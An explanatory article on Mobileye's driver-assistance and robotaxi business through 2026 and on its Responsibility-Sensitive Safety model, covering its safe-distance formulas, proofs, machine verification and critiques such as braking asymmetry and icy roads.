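# Mobileye and the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model for automated driving

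## Mobileye from 1999 to 2026

Mobileye is a Jerusalem company that makes cameras, chips and software for cars. Almost all of its income comes from driver-assistance systems, which warn, brake or steer while a human remains the driver. It also builds a self-driving system for robotaxis, which are ride-hailing cars meant to run without a human driver. Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, founded the company with Ziv Aviram in 1999. By June 2026, more than 230 million cars carried its technology, as Popa reported in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (2026).

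In 2017 Shashua and two colleagues published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical definition of driving carefully enough not to cause a crash. Mobileye's history is relevant to judging the model because its two businesses have such different records. Its driver-assistance systems have been in cars on the road for nearly two decades, and there is a decent body of crash statistics on them. Its robotaxi record consists mostly of announced launch dates.

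### From camera image to braking

Many self-driving developers rely on lidar, a sensor that measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Lidar was far too expensive for ordinary cars in 1999, and Mobileye started instead with a single camera behind the windscreen. A single camera does not measure distance, so the software has to calculate it from geometry.

Stein, Mano and Shashua (2003), in *Vision-based ACC with a Single Camera*, explained how to estimate the distance to a car ahead using one camera. If the camera is at height *H* above a flat road and has a focal length of *f* pixels, a car whose bottom edge appears *y* pixels below the horizon is at distance *Z* = *fH*/*y*. With a camera 1.2 metres up and a focal length of 740 pixels, the bottom of a car 90 metres away appears about ten pixels below the horizon, so a one-pixel error puts the estimate out by roughly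 10%, or 9 metres. At 45 metres, the same pixel error puts it out by about 5%, or a little over 2 metres, because the error in metres grows with the square of the distance.

For a collision warning, the distance to the car ahead matters less than the time left before impact. A single camera can estimate that time without measuring distance or speed, because the car's image grows as the gap closes. If the image's width grows by a factor *S* between two frames taken Δ*t* seconds apart, and the closing speed stays constant, the time to contact is Δ*t*/(*S* − 1). For example, an image that widens from 40 to 41 pixels in a tenth of a second gives *S* = 1.025 and about four seconds to impact.

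Many times a second, software on Mobileye's EyeQ chip picks out vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings, using classifiers trained on labelled images, and it follows each of them from frame to frame. When the time to contact falls below a threshold, the car sounds a warning. If the driver does nothing and the car has automatic emergency braking, the system requests braking. Carmakers and their parts suppliers tune much of that last step, so two car models with the same chip can brake quite differently. This makes it hard to isolate Mobileye's own effect on safety.

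### What the crash studies measured

The best-known independent evidence comes from Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates*, Cicchino (2017) compared cars with and without these systems, using police-reported crashes from 22 US states between 2010 and 2014. Cars with warning alone had 27% fewer crashes in which they ran into the car ahead. Cars with both warning and automatic braking had 50% fewer of these crashes, and 56% fewer that caused injury. However, cars with both systems were struck from behind 20% more often, possibly because hard braking can surprise the driver behind even when it is justified.

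The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, a data-sharing project between carmakers and the US government, also reported in 2025 that automatic braking cut rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes with braking systems that detect people, but no evidence of an effect on unlit roads in the dark.

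These studies tested a class of product, in cars that used cameras, radar and in some cases lidar from several makers. Subaru, whose cars feature heavily in the American research, used its own two-camera system. Mobileye is one of the largest suppliers of such systems, so its products very probably account for some of the benefit, but the percentages are not specific to Mobileye.

Studies of Mobileye's own equipment are smaller and weaker. *A trial of retrofitted advisory collision avoidance technology in government fleet vehicles* (Thompson, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2018) followed 34 government cars in New South Wales that carried a Mobileye warning unit for seven months. Drivers kept longer gaps and held their lanes better while the alerts were on, but returned to their old habits once the alerts were off. More than a quarter of the forward-collision warnings were false alarms with no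 vehicle ahead, and most of the drivers surveyed did not want the system for themselves. A pilot on 38 transit buses in Washington State, which the Transportation Research Board published in 2017, found that buses whose drivers got the alerts had about 72% fewer forward-collision warnings per thousand miles than buses that recorded them silently. Fewer warnings suggest calmer driving, but neither trial was large enough to measure whether the alerts prevented crashes.

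### The split from Tesla

Tesla used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip in the first version of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Model S, with Autopilot on, drove under the trailer of a lorry turning across the road. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. Mobileye replied that that generation's emergency braking was designed for rear-end collisions, not for vehicles crossing the car's path, and that it planned to add that capability in 2018.

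In July 2016, Mobileye and Tesla announced that they would end their partnership, and by September they were arguing in public about why. Shashua told Reuters that Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". Mobileye said that Shashua had warned Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, in 2015 against letting drivers take their hands off the wheel and had received assurances, but that Tesla then released Autopilot in a form that allowed it. Tesla said that after learning of its plan to build its own vision system, Mobileye had tried to make it drop the plan, pay more and commit to Mobileye's future products. Musk had already complained that Mobileye moved slowly because it had to support hundreds of models from older carmakers.

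Both stories could be true, and each company had a reason to prefer its own. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, did not rule on which company had ended the partnership, but it gave some support to Mobileye's complaint. In its 2017 report, the board attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention, and found that Autopilot's design had permitted long periods of disengagement from driving.

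### Intel, the stock market and the end of in-house lidar

Intel bought Mobileye in 2017 for $15.3 billion, took it off the stock exchange, and listed it again in October 2022 at a valuation of about $17 billion, according to Globes, in *Amnon Shashua to step down as Mobileye CEO* (2026). The new shares sold at $21 and raised about $861 million. Intel kept control but sold 38.5 million shares at $42 in June 2023, for about $1.6 billion, and another 50 million at $16.50 in July 2025. Mobileye also spent $100 million buying back shares in the same quarter as the July 2025 sale.

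In January 2024 Mobileye disclosed that its customers held millions of unsold chips and would order fewer, and its share price fell by about a quarter in a day. It fell sharply again that August after Mobileye cut its forecast. The drop of nearly 15% on 23 July 2026 was the largest since August 2024, according to TechNews' *Mobileye Q2 財報優卻不敵財測利空 股價重挫 15%* (2026). On 23 October 2026 the shares closed at $6.54, which was 69% below the price of the 2022 sale and, according to Globes' *Mobileye slumps to new low* (2026), an all-time low.

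Until 2024, Mobileye was developing its own lidar for self-driving cars that could measure an object's speed as well as its distance. In September of that year, it announced that it would close the lidar unit by the end of the year. The closure would affect about 100 jobs, and the unit's budget for 2024 was around $60 million. Mobileye cited the progress of its cameras and imaging radar, and the falling price of other companies' lidar. Its robotaxis still use lidar, which Mobileye now buys from other companies.

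### Robotaxis promised and delivered

Volkswagen, Mobileye and the Israeli car importer Champion Motors announced in October 2018 that they would start a self-driving ride service in Israel in 2019 and run it at full commercial scale by 2022. It never reached the public as a driverless service. Intel bought the transport app Moovit in 2020 for about $900 million, partly to give Mobileye a way to sell rides. In 2021, Mobileye and the car-rental firm Sixt promised robotaxis in Munich in 2022, with bookings through Moovit, but they missed that date.

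Mobileye's more serious robotaxi attempt is with MOIA, Volkswagen's ride-sharing unit. After Volkswagen and Ford gave up on their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022, Volkswagen turned to Mobileye for the system in a robotaxi version of its electric van, the ID. Buzz. Under plans made in 2025, Lyft and the Japanese trading house Marubeni were to bring Mobileye-equipped cars to Dallas as early as 2026, and Uber was to offer the Volkswagen vans in Los Angeles. In October 2025 Shashua said Mobileye was preparing for "the commercialization of driverless robotaxi beginning in 2026", according to CTech.

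In July 2026, MOIA began giving the public free rides in Hamburg in ID. Buzz vans with safety operators aboard, with American launches through Uber and the shuttle operator Beep still planned for later in the year, as Popa reported in *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (2026). Mobileye described the Hamburg service more modestly to investors, as "public rider testing with safety drivers". By the end of October, the company had added closed-track tests in Orlando and an approval for public deployment in Norway, both listed in Gasgoo's *Mobileye Q3 FY2026 Revenue Edges Down 2% YoY to $492 Million* (2026).

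Mobileye does not yet carry passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Shashua called "driver-out performance" a critical milestone still to be reached, in a statement issued with the third-quarter results on 29 October and quoted in Globes' *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (2026). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. The delay is a commercial embarrassment, and it also matters for RSS because the model exists for cars that have no human to fall back on. Mobileye's public rides in Hamburg still have a human in the driver's seat, so they cannot yet show how its driving policy performs alone.

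On 16 June 2026 Mobileye announced that it would run its own robotaxi service in the United States from 2027, starting with about 100 cars in one large city and adding 17,000 over the following five years if all goes well. Riders will book through Moovit, according to InsideEVs' *Mobileye, Supplier Of Robotaxi Tech, Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Fleet*. Popa pointed out that the plan puts Mobileye in competition with companies it supplies. Shashua argues that it will speed up deployment and give Mobileye a share of the recurring income from rides, on top of what it earns from selling the system. A month later Globes reported that Moovit would cut 30% of its workforce.

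### What Volkswagen decided about Wayve

In autumn 2026, Mobileye briefly seemed at risk of losing Volkswagen, its most important robotaxi partner. On 1 October, the German weekly *Der Spiegel* reported, citing three insiders, that Volkswagen had picked the British start-up Wayve to help it catch up in autonomous driving. FinanzNachrichten.de summarised the story the same day in its *Bericht* (2026). A few days later, Herger (2026) wrote in *Wayve In, Mobileye Out?* that, according to *Der Spiegel*, Volkswagen planned to drop Mobileye.

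Other accounts of the same decision do not support that. WinFuture's *Wayve gegen Nvidia* (2026), the fullest of them, reports that Wayve beat Nvidia. About a dozen suppliers had demonstrated their systems in a city in southern Germany, and Audi's chief executive reportedly favoured Nvidia's, but Wayve won on technology and price. Volkswagen's software company, Cariad, is to integrate Wayve's software into hardware that Cariad developed with Bosch. heise online's *Autonomes fahren* (2026) also reports that Wayve beat Nvidia. According to mobiFlip's *Volkswagen* (2026), Volkswagen had looked for a new partner because it found its partnership with Bosch too expensive.

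Volkswagen most likely chose Wayve for the cars it sells to private buyers and left MOIA's vans with Mobileye, at least for the time being. Mobileye still counted Hamburg among its deployments at the end of October. Herger's version needs more support than it has, because he is a long-standing critic of MOIA and had argued for years that Mobileye was the wrong partner. The report of the decision relies on unnamed insiders.

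Even on that reading, the news was bad for Mobileye. Wayve uses end-to-end learned driving, in which one trained neural network turns sensor data into driving commands or a path. Wayve says its system needs neither detailed maps nor hand-written rules, both of which Mobileye sells. In July, Mobileye had told investors that some carmakers were trying "alternative architectures on platforms that carry less risk to their business", but Volkswagen's choice is hard to describe that way.

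Volkswagen's chief executive, Oliver Blume, admitted in September that the last two potential investors in the company's MOIA unit had withdrawn, after talks that had included Uber and Lyft, according to Herger (2026) in *Is MOIA Being Shut Down?*. Mobileye also faces competition to supply the self-driving system for the ID. Buzz. In November the American company May Mobility announced plans for 10,000 driverless ID. Buzz vans running May Mobility's own system, with the first due in 2028, as Stumpf reported in *The VW ID. Buzz Is Getting A New Job As A Robotaxi*.

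### Results and succession in 2026

Mobileye's driver-assistance business continued to grow slowly during this period. Revenue was $1.894 billion in 2025, up 15% from 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was $492 million, down 2% from a year earlier but above analysts' forecasts. The quarterly net loss narrowed by 30% to $67 million. Globes attributed the $3.9 billion net loss for the first nine months to a write-off of intangible assets earlier in the year. Mobileye raised its full-year revenue forecast to between $1.995 billion and $2.02 billion.

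Chip shipments rose 11% over those nine months while world car production fell by about 1%, so a larger share of new cars now has driver assistance. Mobileye also hopes to earn more from each car. It is promoting a version that combines the basic front camera with a map compiled from data that cars on the road send back. Mobileye says the gross profit per unit is well over twice that of the basic product. Stellantis is due to start using this version in 2027, and two large Asian carmakers have also chosen it.

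Shashua announced on 23 July 2026 that he would step down as chief executive once the company found a successor. He was to stay on the board, which had offered him the chair, but he had not yet said whether he would accept. The company called this a planned transition and hired consultants to run the search. Globes' *Mobileye seeks CEO with marketing expertise* (2026) reported that it wanted someone who could sell. When the third-quarter results came out on 29 October, the company had still not named a successor. Globes thought this was probably why the shares fell even though the results were better than analysts had expected.

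### Shashua's other ventures

Shashua has founded several other companies alongside Mobileye. OrCam, which he set up with Aviram in 2010, makes a small camera that clips to glasses and reads text aloud to blind and partially sighted people. AI21 Labs, founded in 2017, builds language models. According to a Globes headline, it was laying off 60% of its staff during 2026. Mentee Robotics makes humanoid robots, and Mobileye agreed in January 2026 to buy it for about $900 million. Shashua was on both sides of that deal, as a co-founder and shareholder of Mentee and as chief executive of Mobileye. He also still publishes theory. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, treat reasoning as a search through possible chains of steps, in which a learner tries a step, has a validator check it, and backs up when it fails. Their main claim is a proof that, under two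 assumptions they call mild, such a learner can efficiently learn to reason from worked examples on problems where the usual training methods fail.

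## How Responsibility-Sensitive Safety defines careful driving

Mobileye's case for RSS begins with the argument that no company can drive enough test miles to prove its car safe. Suppose a car has a small probability *p* of a fatal crash in each hour of driving. If its developer tests it for 1/*p* hours, the chance of no fatal crash is about 37%. For example, if human drivers have one fatal crash per million hours, a car exactly as dangerous as a human has about a 37% chance of driving a million hours without one.

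Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the death rate for human driving at one per million hours, or one per 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. They wanted self-driving cars to be 1,000 times safer because they doubted that society would tolerate deaths caused by machines. By their reasoning, a developer would have to drive at least 30 million miles to show that its car matches humans, and 30 billion to show that it meets the stricter target. They added that changing a single line of the planning software could introduce a new fault, so the count would have to restart.

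### What Waymo's miles can show

If anything, these distances are too short, because a car as dangerous as a human driver would still pass the test 37% of the time. Cutting that to the conventional 5% takes three times as many miles. The American death rate is also lower than the 2017 estimate. The *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 91 million. At that rate, a developer needs about 270 million miles without a death to show that its car beats the average driver, and about 270 billion to show that it is 1,000 times safer.

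By its own count, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the shorter distance. Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) reported two fatal crashes in the first 127 million miles, neither of them Waymo's direct responsibility. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

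Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that dividing miles by deaths makes Waymo look worse than the average American driver. That comparison is shaky because two deaths in 127 million miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 18 million miles to one in 500 million. It also counts each death in a multi-car crash against Waymo's miles alone, while the national rate uses the miles driven by all vehicles. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that it needs about 2 billion.

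Injury crashes are common enough to allow a comparison with human drivers. Waymo had about 180, which is 82% fewer than the just over 1,000 it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It had 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that the institute's own analysis of 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 found 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury result looks solid within the limits of Waymo's figures, which cover only surface streets in cities with hardly any snow and use a comparison group that includes drunk and distracted drivers.

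Koopman would prefer companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates, since an old record cannot rule out a new bug. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, because splitting them up would leave too few in each group. For injuries, restarting the count would cause less delay than it might seem. Waymo's total was 170 million miles in December 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), so it drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026. Average human drivers would have more than 60 injury crashes a month at that pace, so a release that was no better than they are would probably stand out within weeks. Restarting the count is impractical for deaths, because Waymo would need about 150 years to drive even the 2017 paper's 30 billion miles. Even the injury data can be collected only after a release is on public roads, which is the best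 remaining reason to want some kind of proof beforehand.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to relying on simulation to fill that gap, because a simulator can match reality for one version of the software and fail for the next. The new version might occasionally make an odd move that confuses human drivers, and the simulator might not model their confusion. Simulation therefore can't guarantee safety. But Waymo tests every major update in simulation and on real roads, and its injury record suggests that imperfect tests still catch many problems.

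### Why safety stayed out of the reward

The rarity of crashes was already a problem in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016). They wanted a car to learn to negotiate with other drivers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn the highest average reward. Suppose a crash scores −*r* and every other trip scores between −1 and 1. If crashes have probability *p*, they lower the average by *pr*, so the penalty meaningfully affects what the program learns only if *r* is much larger than 1/*p*. If there is one crash in a billion trips, *r* has to be far more than a billion.

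The variance of the reward is then roughly *pr*², which is larger still. The program would need a billion trips on average to see its first crash, so nearly every batch of practice trips contains no crash, and the rare batch with one outweighs everything else the program has learned.

The researchers therefore split the driving policy, the part of the system that decides what the car does. A learned component picks a target speed, a position in the lane, and whether to give way to each nearby car, go ahead of it or just keep clear of it. A second component, which involves no learning, then searches the paths that satisfy hard safety constraints for the one that best fits those choices. The rudimentary constraints used in 2016 kept the path on the road and away from the predicted paths of other cars, so it was only as safe as the predictions. RSS replaces those predictions with limits on what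 other road users can reasonably do.

### Five rules and a following distance

RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's acts could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an interpretation that agrees with human judgement and still lets a car make progress in traffic. They also wanted engineers to be able to check that a car follows it. They started from five rules:

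1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Leave other cars enough room when moving into their path.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Where visibility is poor, take extra care.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do it.

The first rule becomes a formula for the safe distance. Take a follower driving at speed *v* and a leader at speed *u*. The leader suddenly brakes at *B*, the hardest braking that the model allows for. The follower takes a response time *ρ* to react, and in the worst case it spends that time accelerating at *a*. It then brakes at *b* or harder until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

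*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

or zero, if that comes out negative.

The first term is the distance the follower would cover during the response time at its original speed, and the second is the extra distance it covers by accelerating. By the end of the response time, its speed has risen to *v* + *aρ*. A car that brakes steadily stops in a distance equal to its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, which gives the third term. The leader also moves forward while it brakes, so the formula subtracts its stopping distance.

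Comparing where the two cars stop is enough as long as *b* is smaller than *B*. Once the cars reach the same speed, the leader is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end. If the follower can brake harder than the leader, the gap may be smallest while both cars are still moving, and the formula can then give too short a distance.

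For example, suppose both cars are doing 25 m/s (90 km/h), with *a* = 3, *b* = 6 and *B* = 8 m/s².

| | 0.5 s response | 2 s response | 0.5 s response, leader stops instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's travel during the response | 12.9 m | 56.0 m | 12.9 m |
| Follower's braking distance | 58.5 m | 80.1 m | 58.5 m |
| Leader's braking distance, subtracted | 39.1 m | 39.1 m | 0 m |
| Safe distance | 32.3 m | 97.0 m | 71.4 m |

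The two-second rule taught to learner drivers gives a gap of 50 metres at this speed. A computer that reacts in half a second can follow at 32 metres, while a driver who takes two seconds needs almost 100 metres. For reaction times around half a second, each extra tenth of a second adds about 4 metres to the gap.

The last column gives the gap needed if the follower assumes no limit on how hard the leader can brake. This is the safest setting, since it covers even a leader that hits a wall, but it more than doubles the gap, from 32 metres to 71. With cars 5 metres long, one lane can carry about 2,400 cars an hour at 32-metre gaps and fewer than 1,200 at 71 metres. Other drivers would also keep pulling into the larger gaps. If the follower instead assumes that leaders never brake harder than 6 m/s², the gap falls to 19 metres, but the follower may then hit a leader that brakes at 8 m/s².

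The proof works for any of these settings, so whoever chooses the numbers decides how much risk remains. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should choose them, with different values for wet or icy roads. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) compares this to setting speed limits and says that one country might insist on longer gaps while another might prefer cars that blend into traffic.

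### Proper response and the proof

In RSS, a situation on a single-lane road is dangerous as soon as the gap is smaller than the safe distance. Both cars must then follow rules called the "proper response". During the response time, the follower may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still unsafe, it must not set off. The leader must not brake harder than *B*.

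A follower that obeys these rules never runs into the leader. The proof is by induction over time and starts from a moment when the gap is safe. The cars cannot collide unless the gap first shrinks to the safe distance. At that moment the follower has, by definition, just enough room to react and stop, even if the leader brakes as hard as the model allows. The episode ends when the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. A stopped follower moves off only when the gap is safe, and the same argument then applies again.

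Because of this structure, a car using RSS does not have to predict the distant future. It only has to check at each moment whether it is in a dangerous situation and, if so, whether it is responding properly. Under a looser definition of care, a move that looks harmless might make a crash unavoidable ten seconds later, so a checker would have to search through everything the surrounding cars could do in that time.

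A car following RSS can also check each neighbour separately. For cars ahead in the same lane, each check gives an upper limit on acceleration, and a car that obeys the strictest limit obeys them all. This works because RSS does not require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. If it did, a car might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another. To resolve such conflicts, it would have to consider all the cars together, which takes far more computing.

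### Sideways distance and cutting in

Cars never drive in a perfectly straight line, so the sideways rule includes a small margin for wobble. RSS assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other for the response time and then brake sideways until neither is drifting, and the safe sideways distance must leave them at least the margin apart. Suppose one car drifts towards its neighbour at 1 m/s while the neighbour drives straight. With a half-second response, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of 0.8 m/s², they need about 1.3 metres between them plus the margin.

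On a road with several lanes, a situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars side by side are always too close lengthwise, and cars in a queue are always too close sideways, but neither is dangerous on its own. The right response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If that was the sideways distance, because a car alongside drifted over, the drifting car must stop drifting and its neighbour must not move towards it. If it was the lengthwise distance, because a car closed in from behind, the car behind must brake.

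Responsibility-Sensitive Safety defines a reckless cut-in by the lengthwise gap to the car behind. A driver who keeps moving over when that gap is too short has broken the rule. If the gap is safe, the driver changing lanes has done nothing wrong, and the driver behind is then responsible for keeping a safe distance.

### Junctions, swerving and hidden road users

At a junction, a car on the priority road can drive normally as long as traffic on the side road can still stop before entering. If another car has entered anyway and there is room to brake, the priority car must brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car stuck in a junction after its light has turned red. Drivers with a green light have priority over it, but they may not drive into it.

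The same principle covers pedestrians. A car must stop for someone who steps out against a red light if it has room to, but it is not responsible for hitting them if it is already too close. On a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, the car must allow for a standing pedestrian setting off in any direction. With a half-second response time and 2 m/s² for both acceleration and braking, it must keep 50 centimetres from them, on top of its own stopping distance. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, the paper gives 15 metres, although the same values produce about 5.

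The fifth rule applies when another driver fails to respond properly. The car must look for an evasive manoeuvre, by braking, steering or both, that avoids a collision if the other driver carries on as before. The manoeuvre must not break the car's obligations to anyone else nearby, but it may break ordinary traffic rules. Mobileye gives the example of crossing a lane line to avoid an object that suddenly appears. The rule only requires the car to try. It relies on a guess about what the other driver will do next, and the no-collision proof does not depend on it.

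Road users that the car cannot see are the hardest to handle. A car that assumed the worst could not move, because someone could be approaching at enormous speed behind any building. RSS requires a car to allow for a hidden road user in every blind spot, but lets it assume that hidden road users keep within a speed limit set for that kind of place. A car pulling out past a building therefore has to creep forward slowly enough to cope with traffic up to that limit. The car can also ignore situations that could arise only if someone else had already broken the rules.

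The second exception matters on motorways. A car at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop. If it had to allow for a stationary car hidden in front of the one it was following, it would have to stay at least 45 metres back, and drivers often follow more closely than that. RSS lets it assume that the driver ahead is also keeping a safe distance. If that driver swerves at the last second and reveals a stopped car, the car behind must brake and swerve if it can, but it may still crash.

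### Responsibility and "utopia"

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to respond properly to the dangerous situation beforehand. This responsibility is separate from legal liability. When everyone can see everyone else, at least one party to any collision must have failed in this way. The motorway example is an exception, because the driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision, and the driver who crashed did nothing wrong, so nobody is clearly responsible. Dagan (2019), then Mobileye's executive vice president for products and strategy, argued that explicit rules like these would help investigators work out who had complied.

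This is a very different measure from Waymo's crash counts, which include crashes regardless of fault. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a light. Under RSS, the other driver would be responsible for most of these.

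Under RSS, a Waymo that caused real trouble would probably also be blameless. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not approved for freeways took a wrong turn onto US 101 near San Francisco and stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. A couple of minutes later, an SUV pulled around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The Waymo hit no one and broke no rule about distance or acceleration, and RSS barely covers how to choose a sensible place to stop.

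Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove a result they call "utopia", which is that no collisions happen if all road users, including every human driver, cyclist and pedestrian, follow the rules. The result holds only if the chosen numbers match the real world, so that nobody brakes harder than *B* and the road always has enough grip for a car to brake at *b*. The cars must also correctly detect whatever is in view, and Dagan adds that everything else in the vehicle has to work.

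The proof is less complete for hidden road users. Its main step assumes that when two road users cannot see each other, a third is blocking the view and keeping a safe distance from both. This assumption fails when a building blocks the view. The speed limits for hidden traffic are meant to deal with buildings, but the proof does not work through that case.

A single RSS car in ordinary traffic has a weaker guarantee, which is that its own decisions will not cause a crash if the assumptions hold. Other drivers can still hit it. When a car is surrounded by traffic in the middle lane of a motorway, no manoeuvre can protect it from all the vehicles around it, and the only way to rule out being in that position is not to drive.

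## Tests of the model and objections to it

### Checking the proofs by machine

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand, some only as sketches. A computer can check every step of a proof once someone has stated the model precisely enough for the software to handle. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, did this for cars on a straight road and found some problems with the 2017 paper, such as its assumption that each car always knows the others' exact speeds, with no delay. They then examined nine automatic verification tools and found none that could express the rules, let alone prove them safe.

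Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, got further with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In their model, each car repeatedly picks any acceleration that RSS allows and then moves under the laws of motion for a while. The proof covers all of these choices at once. It depends on a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every round:

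*x*₁ + *v*₁²/(2*b*) ≤ *x*₂ + *v*₂²/(2*B*)

Here *x*₁ and *v*₁ are the follower's position and speed, *x*₂ and *v*₂ are the leader's, *b* is the braking the follower can count on, and *B* is the leader's hardest braking. In words, the follower can always stop behind the point where the leader would stop.

Strauss and Mitsch proved that two cars in one lane never collide if they obey the rules, whether they are travelling in the same direction or towards each other. They also proved that the safe distance cannot be any shorter, because if the cars start even slightly closer, some behaviour that the rules allow will end in a crash.

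The proof leaves sideways movement for later work, so it doesn't cover the rules for lane changes and cut-ins. A car has to stop before it can reverse, which keeps the lengthwise cases separate, but it can drift left and then right without stopping. The proof also omits tyre friction, which would have made the equations of motion much harder to handle.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) restated each RSS rule as a condition and a response. The condition uses only what is true now, such as the current gap and speeds. The response is a way of driving, such as braking steadily to a stop once the response time is over. Each rule then needs a proof that no collision follows if the condition is true when the response begins. The response must also be responsible behaviour, because other road users' proofs depend on it.

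A car therefore never collides if, at every moment, it either meets the condition of some rule or is carrying out a response that it began in time. But the car needs a rule for every situation it could meet, and each rule needs its own proof. Hasuo admits that the number of situations is huge, but thinks the effort is worthwhile because a proof remains valid once it is done. Even so, he considers a world with no crashes unrealistic, since human drivers will not all follow the rules.

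### When the follower has better brakes

Both of these proofs assume that *b* is smaller than *B*, and Hasuo calls the assumption crucial. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) worked out what goes wrong without it. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, paid for the research and employed Weast.

The RSS formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision that happens while they are still moving. Suppose a follower at 30 m/s brakes at 9 m/s² and a leader at 20 m/s brakes at 3 m/s², with no response delay. The follower needs 50 metres to stop and the leader needs 67, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the follower starts 10 m/s faster, and the difference shrinks at 6 m/s² (9 minus 3), so their speeds match only after 1.7 seconds. By then the follower has gained 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 metres on the leader, and the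 cars will have collided if the initial gap was shorter than that.

Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for this case. If the follower is still closing at speed *w* when the response time ends, it gains another *w*²/(2(*b* − *B*)) before the speeds match, on top of what it gained during the response time. Their version doesn't check that both cars are still moving when the speeds match, so it can overstate the distance needed, which errs on the safe side. For a follower at 25 m/s braking at 9 m/s² and a leader at 10 m/s braking at 8 m/s², with no delay, it gives more than 110 metres when less than 30 would be enough.

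A car can avoid the original error by assuming that every vehicle ahead has better brakes than its own, but this assumption makes gaps longer. A company that wanted its cars to follow heavy lorries more closely would have to put the lorries' weaker brakes into the formula, and would then need the correction.

### Ice and the choice of numbers

Grip is a much bigger problem. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s, with a half-second response time and acceleration of 0.3 g (1 g is 9.8 m/s²). Each figure is for the worst case within its range.

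| Leader's hardest braking | Follower on ice (0.05–0.1 g) | Follower with moderate grip (0.3–0.4 g) | Follower with good grip (0.6–1.0 g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 663.5 m | 68.2 m | 8.8 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 m | 100.1 m | 40.5 m |
| Above 1 g | 727.2 m | 131.9 m | 72.4 m |

If the car ahead can brake at 0.7 to 1.0 g, a following car needs a gap of 40.5 metres with good grip and 695 metres on ice. A following car that left a 40.5-metre gap and then reached ice could hit the stopped car at about 24 m/s, almost its original speed.

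Measuring the road more carefully cannot solve this problem, because conditions can change during braking. On a snowy road, the car in front might brake in a cleared tyre track while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice. Brakes also weaken when they overheat, and a car in a tight bend has less grip left for stopping. If a car assumed the worst conditions everywhere, it would leave a gap of more than half a kilometre on a dry road in summer.

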